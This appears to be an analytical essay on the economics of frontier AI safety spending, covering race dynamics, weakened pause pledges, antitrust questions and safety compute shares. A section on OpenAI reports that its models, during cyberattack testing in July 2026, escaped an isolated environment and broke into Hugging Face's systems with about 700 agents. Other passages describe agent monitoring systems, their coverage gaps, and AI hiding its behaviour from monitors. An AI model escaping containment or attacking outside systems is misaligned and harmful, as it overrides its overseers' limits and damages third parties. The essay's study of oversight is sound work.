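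In February 2026, Anthropic issued version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped its promise to pause training or delay release if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping alone would not help anyone while rivals carried on.

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and publicly announce the change, and its own safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 is looser. It describes its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and the company's own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. In its framework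 of the same month, Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached its highest risk level. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers now consider pledges of this kind weakened.

OpenAI's condition limits how far the company can lower its safeguards. Two developers that both follow it can't push each other into lowering theirs, because each may do so only after someone else has released a dangerous system without comparable protection. However, the least careful developer can trigger the clause for everyone, and more developers make such a release more likely. If each rival has a 10% chance of making one in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 19% with two rivals and 57% with eight. Three of the nine developers in the July index got failing grades.

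A company's statement that rivals forced its decision is weak evidence by itself, because a developer that wanted to drop an expensive promise for some other reason would also prefer to blame competitors. The timing is ambiguous too, because models had become much more capable by 2026 and the thresholds were closer. A pledge to stop at a distant threshold doesn't yet restrict a company, which may reconsider the pledge as the threshold gets closer, with or without pressure from rivals.

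Pressure from investors may add to pressure from rivals. Mills reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to go public at valuations of trillions of dollars, which they can justify only by releasing steadily better models. Once their shares trade, they will also face the quarterly profit forecasts that Caskey and Ozel studied. Lack of cash is less likely to be a problem for now. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's share prospectus, reports that Anthropic has $131 billion in cash, although it has committed about $800 billion to computing.

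Anthropic's structure may protect it from some of this pressure. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders have 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake will generally elect the majority of the board. The company must also balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Outside investors will find it hard to remove managers who slow down, but the managers may still want to stay ahead of OpenAI.

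### Calls for a joint slowdown

If competition is the obstacle, developers should be willing to accept a limit that applies to all of them. In 2026 several said they would. Within days of each other, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, each of these offers depends on several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that outsiders can verify. None of the offers defines what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

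In September, Amodei went further and called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will do the rest only if the whole industry does. In the prospectus, Anthropic also describes using AI to speed up AI research as the core of its business plan, and warns that it will lose to its rivals without it.

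Companies can sometimes restrain each other without a formal agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-maximising developers that can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to a full race. When they are equally capable, both pause if their capabilities are not too far above a safety threshold, which rises over time, and both race if they are far above it. Faster progress in safety, greater danger and more patient developers all favour restraint. But the developers may still race even when safety improves almost as fast as AI capabilities can, so better safety research can't guarantee restraint. The model also suggests that restraint is easier to start before both companies are far above the threshold.

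Gan's model similarly implies that one developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. In the model, developers would also slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their discoveries immediately, because nobody could then get ahead. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes races more dangerous, because their teams learn how strong a rival is but can't use what it knows. In practice, developers publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they release.

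An agreement to slow down may break competition law. If companies agree to improve their products more slowly, customers get weaker products for their money, the kind of harm antitrust law exists to prevent. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. The subscribers argue that the companies' leaders in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

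The developers disagree about how much antitrust law restricts their cooperation on safety. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work need not wait for one. Both could be right about different kinds of cooperation. Two developers can share a method for detecting dangerous behaviour without agreeing on output or release dates, but to control the pace of frontier development they would have to agree on how fast to go. Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

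There are good arguments for and against exempting safety agreements from competition law. In the small model, two developers that agree to put 90% of their effort into safety cut the chance of disaster from 33% to 10%, and a court that blocked the agreement would leave everyone worse off. But an exemption could also cover an agreement that mainly protects the leading companies from newcomers, and those companies would describe it as a safety agreement too. A government can avoid part of this problem by setting the limit itself, because companies that obey a public rule have not agreed it among themselves.

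The United States has not set such a limit. On September 29, six companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, the accord commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits but has no penalties and no limit on development speed. Gan expects it to lower risk only by increasing safety effort, because developers still gain as much as before from going faster.

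### Whether safety attracts customers

Competition can also reward safety if customers want it. Fortune reported Amodei's view that Anthropic's safety work had "synergies" with making models that appeal to companies, because "businesses value trust and reliability". In that case, safety work also helps a developer win the race, and the trade-off between speed and safety is weaker than in the theoretical models. In the first of those models, the equilibrium safety share rises from 67% to 71% if customers choose between the two developers according to speed multiplied by the square root of safety.

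Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 suggests that commercial pressure can both encourage and discourage caution. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, quotes the company's warning that any safety controversy or incident, "whether actual or perceived", could seriously damage the business. A company that expects to lose customers after an accident has a commercial reason to prevent one. In the prospectus, Anthropic also warns that the rules it supports could slow its growth relative to competitors, and that regulators could use its disclosures to treat it more strictly than less transparent companies.

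Being careful has already brought Anthropic into conflict with one large customer. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, because those purposes could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warns that other customers may delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts.

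Lawyers write the risk section of a prospectus to protect the company from lawsuits, so it lists possible losses but not their likelihood. That section can't show whether safety wins more business than it loses. The Pentagon dispute is also about which uses a company allows, and a customer may object to such limits while still wanting a model that makes few mistakes.

Surveys of deployers seem to offer more direct evidence. McKinsey found that organisations investing at least $25 million in responsible AI were far more likely to credit AI with more than 5% of their operating profit. Safety work might produce that profit by letting a company use AI for more valuable tasks. But the profit may come first, because a company that earns a lot from AI has more to protect and more money to spend on protecting it. Cohn and Wardlaw found that firms improve safety when they have more cash.

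Size alone could also explain the link between responsible-AI spending and profit from AI, because the organisations with the biggest budgets are mostly very large and run more AI projects. McKinsey could test whether the spending leads to profit or the reverse by surveying the same firms again. If the spending produces profit, firms that raised their budgets in one year should earn more from AI in later years than similar firms that didn't. Budgets should rise after profit does if profit pays for the spending.

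Customers' choices would provide better evidence. A developer could offer a randomly chosen group of business customers a version of its model with stricter limits on what agents may do, then compare their contract renewal rate with that of other business customers. But customers who renewed would mostly be rewarding protection they can notice, not the prevention of rare failures.

### Which observations need competition to explain them

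Most of the lag among deployers can be explained without competitive pressure. A firm with no rivals could also leave its payment agent unsupervised because it had seen no accidents, had no trained staff or expected suppliers to bear the loss. In Tsoy's model, competition among deployers generally raises safety above the level that would maximise their joint profit. The injury studies show that profit targets and cash shortages can reduce safety, but a monopoly can have both.

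The emissions results are harder to explain without competition. Garages with more competitors nearby pass more cars. Customers' desire for a pass and the harm to the public from fumes don't explain this difference, because both apply to every garage. Since the public bears that harm, a garage has little reason to be strict, and competition adds a reason to be lenient.

Among frontier developers, the clearest example of competitive pressure is a safety pledge whose terms depend on what rivals do. A company that writes such a pledge has already identified the danger and a response to it, so ignorance of the risk can't explain the terms. Unclear ownership or missing skills might stop the company from carrying out a safeguard, but neither would give it a reason to drop the safeguard when another company releases a dangerous model. If outsiders bear the losses, that could explain why a company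 promises little, but not why it would promise more when its rivals do.

The condition can still have two motives. A developer may fear losing customers, or it may believe, as Kaplan argued, that stopping alone would do no good because someone else would build the same system. A developer that cared nothing for profit could hold the second view. How a developer treats safeguards that protect its own users and computers can help show which motive it has, because those safeguards remain useful whatever rivals build. If a competitor catches up, a developer worried only about futility should keep paying for them, while one that fears losing customers may cut them too.

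## What frontier developers spend on safety

Frontier developers have published few figures on their safety spending. The best known are percentages of computing power, which is usually a developer's largest cost, but each percentage is based on a different total.

| Company and figure | What it counts | What it is a percentage of |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 20%, promised in July 2023 | Research on controlling AI much smarter than people | The computing power OpenAI had secured by then |
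| Anthropic, about 6%, estimated for one week in July 2026 | Research that serves only safety | The computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development that week |
| OpenAI, about 20%, reported in August 2026 | A new system for monitoring the riskiest work | The computing cost of the work it monitors |

These figures therefore don't show that OpenAI devotes three times as large a share of its computing power to safety as Anthropic does.

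### One week at Anthropic

On September 17, 2026, days after Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It measures how much of Anthropic's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic argues outsiders can verify the use of computing power more easily than most other inputs to AI research.

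Between July 13 and 20, safety research accounted for about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT Home (IT之家), reports that the estimate excludes work that makes a model both safer and more capable. It also excludes the computing power for safety classifiers, which are programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. Anthropic therefore calls the estimate conservative.

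News reports differ on what a second figure in the disclosure, 12%, measures. IT之家 (IT Home) reports that safety work used about 12% of computing power when Anthropic counted only AI-driven research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead reports that AI-driven research made up 12% of all research computing. If IT之家 is right, safety's share of computing is about twice as large in AI-driven research as in research overall, but if EconoTimes is right, the 12% doesn't measure safety spending at all.

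One week can't establish a trend, because a developer's use of computing power changes sharply when a large training run starts or stops. Suppose research uses 100 units in a week, of which 6 go to safety and 40 to one training run. If the run ends and nothing replaces it, safety research still uses 6 units, but its share rises to 10%. If a second run of the same size starts alongside the first, the share falls to about 4%.

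Computing power is also an imperfect measure of effort. Anthropic points out that safety research often needs much less of it than training a frontier model. A team that spends a month reading an agent's logs uses a lot of staff time and almost no computing power. A developer could therefore have a tenth of its researchers working on safety and still report that safety uses 2% or 3% of its computing power.

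Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, according to R&D World. If all of that had gone on computing and the July week was typical, safety research would have used about $580 million of computing in those six months. The actual amount was probably lower, because the research budget also pays for staff.

Anthropic also uses computing power to monitor its own agents. In August, one system checked more than a billion agent decisions before the agents carried them out, and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviews what agents have already done and marks about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. People read about 50 of those. Nearly all of this oversight is automated, so a count of safety staff would leave out most of it. A measure of safety research might too, since routine monitoring isn't research.

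No outsider has yet had the access needed to check these numbers, though Anthropic plans to let its outside evaluators see roughly what its own risk assessors see. The company has a commercial interest in appearing careful, but 6% isn't an especially flattering share, which makes the figure a little more believable.

### Research that makes a model both safer and more useful

Suppose a wholesaler uses an AI agent to make payments, and the developer trains the underlying model not to invent bank details. The agent then sends less money to the wrong accounts, so the research has made the agent safer. It has also made the agent worth more to the wholesaler, so the developer might have done the same research even with no interest in safety.

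This work should count towards a measure of how well customers are protected, because it prevents losses whatever the developer's motive, but a measure of how much a developer gives up for safety should include only what it would not have spent for commercial reasons. Anthropic's estimate is closer to the second measure because it excludes mixed work, though even pure safety research may help to sell a model.

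The share of resources a developer devotes to safety can change several times over depending on how it is defined. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, illustrate how a developer might report its use of computing power. In their example, 64% goes to research that improves capabilities, 4% to other research such as safety work, and 4% to safeguard classifiers. Most of the rest serves customers or stands idle. The table shows the safety share under different definitions, assuming that all of the other research is safety research.

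| What counts as safety | Safety (points) | Total (points) | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the safety research, with the rest counted as capabilities work | 2 | 68 (all research) | 3% |
| All of the safety research | 4 | 100 (all computing power) | 4% |
| All of the safety research | 4 | 68 (all research) | 6% |
| Safety research and classifiers | 8 | 72 (research and classifiers) | 11% |
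| Safety research, classifiers and 10 points of mixed research | 18 | 72 (research and classifiers) | 25% |

The example is invented, although its 6% happens to match Anthropic's estimate. For the same computers doing the same work, the share ranges from 3% to 25% depending on what is counted. If a company's reported share rose from 6% to 11%, it could therefore have nearly doubled its safety work or just begun counting its classifiers.

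In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose counting doubtful cases as capabilities work. They want a definition that governments or companies could use to limit the computing power that goes into improving AI. Because they expect some developers to relabel capabilities research to get around the limit, they would rather misclassify some harmless work than let that happen. They also treat activities that need little computing power as too small to matter, which is reasonable for a limit on computing but would leave much of the safety work that people do by hand out of a measure of safety spending.

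If developers were required to spend a minimum amount on safety, they would have the same reason to relabel capabilities work as safety work. Counting doubtful cases as capabilities work would guard against that too, but it would give no credit for research that serves both purposes and does prevent harm. For tracking one company over time, keeping the definition of safety work consistent matters more than exactly which definition is used.

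*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that companies should regularly report how much computing power they use for AI research, safety research and outside customers, and that independent auditors should verify the reports. Lifland wants these reports mainly as a basis for slowing AI development. If all the companies used the same definitions, the reports would also give outsiders the first regular data for comparing the share of computing power each company devotes to safety research.

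### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, a problem it called superalignment. It promised the team 20% of "the compute we've secured to date", to be used over four years. The promise covered only what the company had secured by mid-2023, though many people took it to mean a fifth of OpenAI's computing power.

OpenAI's computing capacity has grown so much since it made the promise that a fifth of what it had then is a small share of what it has now. *AI Chip Users Documentation*, from the research group Epoch AI, puts the power capacity of OpenAI's computers at 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If OpenAI had secured 0.2 gigawatts when it made the promise, a fifth would be 0.04 gigawatts, or about 7% of its capacity at the end of 2024 and 2% at the end of 2025.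 The share of actual computing would be smaller still, because newer chips do more work with the same power. However, "secured" may also have covered chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would make the promise larger.

The team apparently never received the 20%. In May 2024, Fortune reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more computing power, according to about half a dozen people familiar with the team. One said the company had never explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or most of it in the last year. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he resigned that month that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team, less than a year after creating it.

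Fortune's sources were anonymous, and researchers usually want more computing power than they get. But Leike complained publicly under his own name. OpenAI could also have kept to the wording of its promise while giving the team very little in its first year. Others can hold a developer to a promised safety share only if it specifies the total the share is taken from, the period it covers and the kinds of work that count.

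### How many people work on safety

Staff counts could capture the safety work that needs little computing power. The Future of Life Institute asks about safety teams in the company survey for its index. By June 2026, five of the nine companies had answered: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai. xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba Cloud had not. Three of those four received failing grades overall, so staff counts from the survey will probably make the industry look better than it is. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

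Even a company that answers has to decide whom to count. Alibaba Cloud, for example, divides safety work between the team that builds its Qwen models and a company-wide security team. Counting only the people who work on the models would give a much smaller number than counting everyone who protects Alibaba's systems. A developer could also include or leave out lawyers, moderators who handle abusive users, and engineers who build classifiers.

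Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who worked on governance, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most things people can, and that departures had reduced this to about 16. These figures are one person's estimate, cover a narrow kind of safety work, and are too old to show how many people OpenAI employs on safety now.

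Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the number of people working full time on technical AI safety doubled from about 300 in 2022 to about 600 in 2025. The estimate covers the whole field, including universities and nonprofits, so it doesn't show how many of the 600 work for frontier developers.

Company accounts reveal little about safety spending because accounting rules require companies to report research costs, but not to separate safety research from the rest. Epoch AI has divided the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into computing for research, other computing, staff and everything else. None of these categories isolates safety, and for Anthropic even staff costs can't be separated. Anthropic has promised to publish a public benefit report every year, and the first of the five goals in its *2026 Public Benefit Report*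 (2026) is to solve the technical problems of AI safety. Outsiders could track Anthropic's safety spending over time if each edition reported it using the same definition.

Job advertisements are a more promising source. Epoch AI archives Anthropic's and OpenAI's advertisements daily. Researchers could use the archive to count safety vacancies and check whether they stay open longer than other research posts. This would help to show whether the companies are short of skilled candidates or give safety a low priority.

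### How fast safety spending would have to grow

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. That is an annual rate of close to $40 billion, about 90 times the $433 million it spent in 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. OpenAI was due to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, Epoch AI reports.

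A developer whose computing grows this fast has to expand its safety work just as fast to keep the safety share constant. The table starts from Anthropic's 6% and assumes its research computing also grows fourfold a year.

| Yearly growth in safety computing | Share after one year | Share after two years | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 6% | 6% | 1 |
| Threefold | 4.5% | 3.4% | 0.8 |
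| Twofold | 3% | 1.5% | 0.5 |
| None | 1.5% | 0.4% | 0 |

Doubling the computing used for safety every year might be enough for research on finding deception in models, since a method may need only modest changes for the next model. But the computing used for monitoring has to grow as fast as the use of agents, unless each action takes less computing to monitor.

Use of agents is growing even faster than total spending. Epoch AI found that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling roughly every month. At Anthropic, the share of AI research and development that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to about 26% in August. This growth may raise the safety share even if priorities don't change, because work that safety researchers used to do by hand uses computing power, and so is counted, once an agent takes it over.

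It would be fairer to compare the number of safety researchers at a company with its total number of researchers than with its computing. McAleese estimates that the safety field doubled in three years, which looks slow beside a ninetyfold growth in computing, but developers don't increase the number of capabilities researchers ninetyfold either. Nobody can yet calculate how a frontier developer's safety computing responds to its total computing, because that requires at least two figures for safety's share of computing, measured in the same way.

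### OpenAI before and after July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the following month and found that about 700 AI agents had joined the attack.

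OpenAI described its response on August 18. *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the results the developer wants. OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its research systems and test them for weaknesses. It also put its largest planned training run on hold and ran smaller training jobs in the meantime to test its safeguards.

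The new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI said it would not charge customers for this. OpenAI's total added cost depends on how much of its computing the system covers. The table shows the added cost for every $100 OpenAI would spend without monitoring.

| Computing covered | Cost of monitoring | Monitoring as % of all computing |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $2 | 2% |
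| $25 | $5 | 5% |
| $50 | $10 | 9% |
| $100 | $20 | 17% |

In August, the system covered only the riskiest work, so monitoring probably took up much less than 17% of OpenAI's computing. METR reported in October, in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when METR's three-week test began. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published the same month, says the company now monitors every such run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. If monitoring still adds 20% to the cost of what it covers, this wider coverage has raised OpenAI's total spending on monitoring since August.

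The pause may have cost little money. At $50 billion a year, two weeks of all OpenAI's computing would cost about $1.9 billion, but the paused training used only part of that computing, and the company could use the idle computers for other work. The lost time mattered more, because OpenAI delayed new models by at least two weeks while its rivals carried on. This is evidence against the idea that competition always prevents a developer from pausing alone. But the delay was short, and a developer that has just had a breach may lose more customers by carrying on than by pausing.

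It isn't clear how much of the new spending was due to the breach. On August 7, an unreleased model called Astra did so well in tests that OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the "critical" level for cyber risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. Astra was not involved in the breach, so OpenAI might have increased its monitoring anyway. Constantin names both the breach and the test results as reasons for the pause.

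Sam Altman called the breach the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally", according to Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*. OpenAI already knew that its models were good at cyberattacks, since it was testing them for that, but it learned from the breach that its test environment could not contain them. It also had to expect lawsuits and closer attention from regulators if something similar happened again. The victim was another company, so the response shows that a developer will sometimes pay to prevent harm to others, at least once that harm has become public.

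### Whether developers without the incident spent more

If the breach revealed a danger that all frontier developers face, OpenAI's rivals should have increased their safety spending too. If they didn't, OpenAI was probably responding to its own losses, or to weaknesses that its rivals didn't share.

Attitudes changed well beyond OpenAI. Transformer reports that more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies, including senior executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a statement warning that AI capabilities could soon grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. The signatories asked the US government to support developing ways to slow automated AI research, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Endorsing it required no spending, so it is weak evidence about the companies' budgets.

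Anthropic said in August that it saw no need to slow down. It has since published its measurements and announced its plan for outside evaluators, and in November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) devoted a section to the company's voluntary steps. These steps may have required more staff and computing power, but they followed both the breach and Amodei's call for a slowdown, and either could have prompted them.

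It is also hard to say which developers had no incident. Transformer mentions cases involving other companies that occurred during internal tests and went unnoticed for months. Another developer with no known incidents may not have looked closely enough, as may also be true of the firms that reported no breaches in the British security survey.

Anthropic's 6% safety share could help to show whether developers respond to one another's failures, because it dates from mid-July, before OpenAI announced its new monitoring. If Anthropic measured several more weeks in the same way and the share had risen, that would suggest that they do. The measurement would also need to include monitoring, because OpenAI's spending rose there and Anthropic's might have too.

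## What the explanations predict as capabilities grow

A frontier developer can spend more on safety every year while safety's share of its spending falls, because its other uses of computing power are growing so fast. Most explanations for the lag imply that safety spending will rise, but they differ about its share.

### A formula for the safety share

Suppose a developer's research computing grows by a factor g in a year, and its safety spending has an elasticity e with respect to that computing. Safety spending then grows by a factor g^e, so the safety share is multiplied by

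g^e / g = g^(e − 1)

If research computing grows as fast as total computing, the spending figures in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* imply that g is about 4 for Anthropic and about 3 for OpenAI. The table starts from Anthropic's 6% in July 2026. Its figures are illustrative because nobody has measured e for any developer.

| Elasticity (e) | Growth in safety spending (g = 4) | Share after one year (g = 4) | Share after two years (g = 4) | Share after one year (g = 2) |
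|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 2.4-fold | 3.6% | 2.2% | 4.7% |
| 1 | 4-fold | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| 1.2 | 5.3-fold | 7.9% | 10.4% | 6.9% |

The 0.64 comes from an example in Gordon and Loeb's model with a $40 million loss. It describes how spending responds to the potential loss, so it applies here only if a developer's potential losses grow as fast as its computing.

The last column matters because growth may slow. Epoch AI estimated that the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so their computing power could grow faster than the total supply. Once they use most of that supply, their growth will depend on how fast chipmakers can expand. The share will then change less each year in either direction, so a developer whose share starts falling more slowly may not have changed its priorities.

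### A forecast from each explanation

| Explanation | Amount spent on safety | Safety share | What would raise the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses that fall on others | Rises with what the developer itself can lose | Probably falls | Liability for more of the harm |
| Unseen risk | Jumps after incidents | Jumps, then drifts down | More frequent incidents, or better estimates of the danger |
| Unclear ownership | Rises once, when someone gets the task and the budget | Changes little after that | An owner for each new kind of safety work |
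| Missing skills and tools | Rises only as fast as experts can use it | Falls while experts are scarce | AI that can do safety research |
| Competition | Rises more slowly than other spending | Falls as a lead becomes more valuable | A limit that also binds rivals |

If developers ignore losses that fall on others, e is the elasticity of safety spending with respect to the developer's own potential loss, multiplied by the elasticity of that loss with respect to computing. Suppose the first is 0.64 and the second is 0.5, so that the most a developer can lose doubles when its computing quadruples. Then e is 0.32, and the share falls from 6% to 2.3% in a year. To keep the share at 6%, the developer's own potential loss would have to grow almost ninefold. A new liability law could raise it that much once, but is very unlikely to do so every year.

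If developers underestimate risks until something goes wrong, the share should rise in steps. Suppose an incident makes a developer double its safety share to 12%, after which safety spending triples each year while computing quadruples. The share falls to 9% after one year, to less than 7% after two, and back to 6% after about two years and five months. A forecast based on a single measurement soon after an incident would therefore be too high.

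Unclear ownership is less likely to hold back spending at companies that already have safety teams. But agents create tasks that no team used to have, such as checking what agents do during a training run. OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when METR's test began, and similar gaps can appear whenever research changes faster than teams' responsibilities.

A shortage of experts may ease if AI can do more of the safety research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes progress on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI system can rerun the code behind a published paper and check that it gets the same results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the test fifteen months later. Safety researchers could use this ability to check many more experiments, but capabilities researchers can use it too. The safety share rises only if safety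 research had a worse staff shortage than capabilities research, or if the developer chooses to give safety more of the new capacity.

The effect of competition may depend less on the number of rivals than on how much each thinks a lead is worth. In the small race model with two developers, the safety share falls from 67% to 50% if r, which measures how much a small lead helps, rises from 1 to 2. If computing quadruples over the same period, safety spending still triples, which gives an elasticity of about 0.8. An outsider who knew only these totals couldn't tell whether competition had lowered the share or developers were getting less protection from each extra dollar.

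### Why the share may rise without new rules

Customers may refuse to give agents more power until the agents are safer. The wholesaler might let an agent that occasionally makes mistakes pay $500 invoices, but would want far fewer mistakes before raising the limit to $50,000. Most of the large American companies in the PYMNTS survey did not yet let agents act on their own. Developers that want to sell to such companies therefore have a commercial reason to spend more on safety, and that reason gets stronger as agents can do more valuable work.

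Growth also makes rare failures easier for a developer to see. A wholesaler whose agent makes 50,000 payments a year would wait 20 years, on average, for a failure that happens once in a million payments. A developer with a thousand such customers would hear of about 50 a year if the customers noticed and reported them. The developer could then find the cause and measure whether a fix worked. This doesn't help with a catastrophe that has never happened, or with a failure that arises only once a model reaches a new level of capability.

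Monitoring may grow faster than safety research or total computing, because it has to cover every new agent. The next table gives an invented example in which total computing quadruples each year, safety research doubles and monitoring grows eightfold.

| | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computing | 100 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Safety research | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Monitoring | 2 | 16 | 128 |
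| Safety research and monitoring, as % of all computing | 8% | 7% | 9.5% |
| Safety research alone, as % of all computing | 6% | 3% | 1.5% |

The share of computing used for monitoring and research combined falls at first and then rises, while the share for research alone falls throughout. Research can reveal that an AI system has learned to hide what it is doing, which a monitor can miss because it catches only behaviour its designers knew to look for. A developer could therefore truthfully report a rising safety share while using a shrinking share of its computing to study the problems it understands least.

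### Why it may fall

Safety research may not need to grow as fast as computing, because researchers may be able to adapt a method for detecting deception in one model to the next. Safety's share of spending could then fall without any loss of protection.

Safety spending may also lag because AI raises the return on capabilities research more than the return on safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes that by the end of the race to superhuman AI, a given amount of computing produces capabilities research ten times as fast as at the start. The paper's baseline assumes no such gain for safety research. A developer that shared these assumptions would give up more and more capabilities research for each unit of computing power it moved to safety. This reason would not apply if AI sped up both kinds of research equally.

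The rewards for safety may also encourage developers to prevent the wrong failures. Customers pay for fewer mistakes in their own work, while a loss of control over AI would mostly harm people who never bought the product. Developers have also weakened their pledges to pause as models approached the danger thresholds, when they had the most to lose from pausing.

The present evidence better supports a rise for monitoring and reliability, and a fall for research on dangers that customers don't pay to avoid. OpenAI extended its monitoring within months of the July 2026 incident, and monitoring costs grow with use, but nothing comparable makes safety research quadruple every year.

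### How much should society spend?

A falling share is a problem only if spending is below the best level. The Stanford economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates that level for society as a whole. In the model, people can give up some consumption now to lower a one-time risk that AI kills everyone. If s is the fraction of national income (GDP) spent on this, the best s satisfies

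s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is the value of a person's remaining years divided by one year's consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, or roughly 180 times average yearly consumption. If effectiveness is 0.01 and the risk is 1%, the product of the three is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, so society should spend nearly 1.8% of GDP.

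In Jones's full baseline, the best budget is much larger, at 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk of extinction after that decade from 1% to 0.67%. The baseline assumes that spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. These figures leave out the value of future generations, and would be higher if it were included.

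However, the best budget was zero in a third of the simulations, either because the risk was very small or because spending barely reduced it. Gordon and Loeb's model for a single firm has the same kind of threshold. The effectiveness of spending is also the least certain input, because nobody knows how much a given sum would reduce the risk of extinction. If spending a year's GDP removed 20% of the avoidable risk instead of half, the best budget would be 7.2% of GDP.

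Jones's percentages can't serve directly as targets for a developer. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said the right amount was at least 1% of US GDP, or over $310 billion a year, which is more than three times what Anthropic and OpenAI together spend on computing. Much of the cost of reducing the risk might instead be output lost by developing AI more slowly. Jones's comparison with the Covid-19 pandemic supports this reading, because the 4% of GDP that the United States "spent" on reducing deaths was mostly economic activity that didn't take place.

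The same values show how far a developer's interests can differ from society's. If avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, it is worth about $34 trillion to the 340 million people in the United States. For the owners of a developer worth $1 trillion, a 1% chance of losing the whole company is an expected loss of $10 billion, about 1/3,400 as much. The owners and managers would die too, so each has a further reason to be careful, but this adds only the value of their own life.

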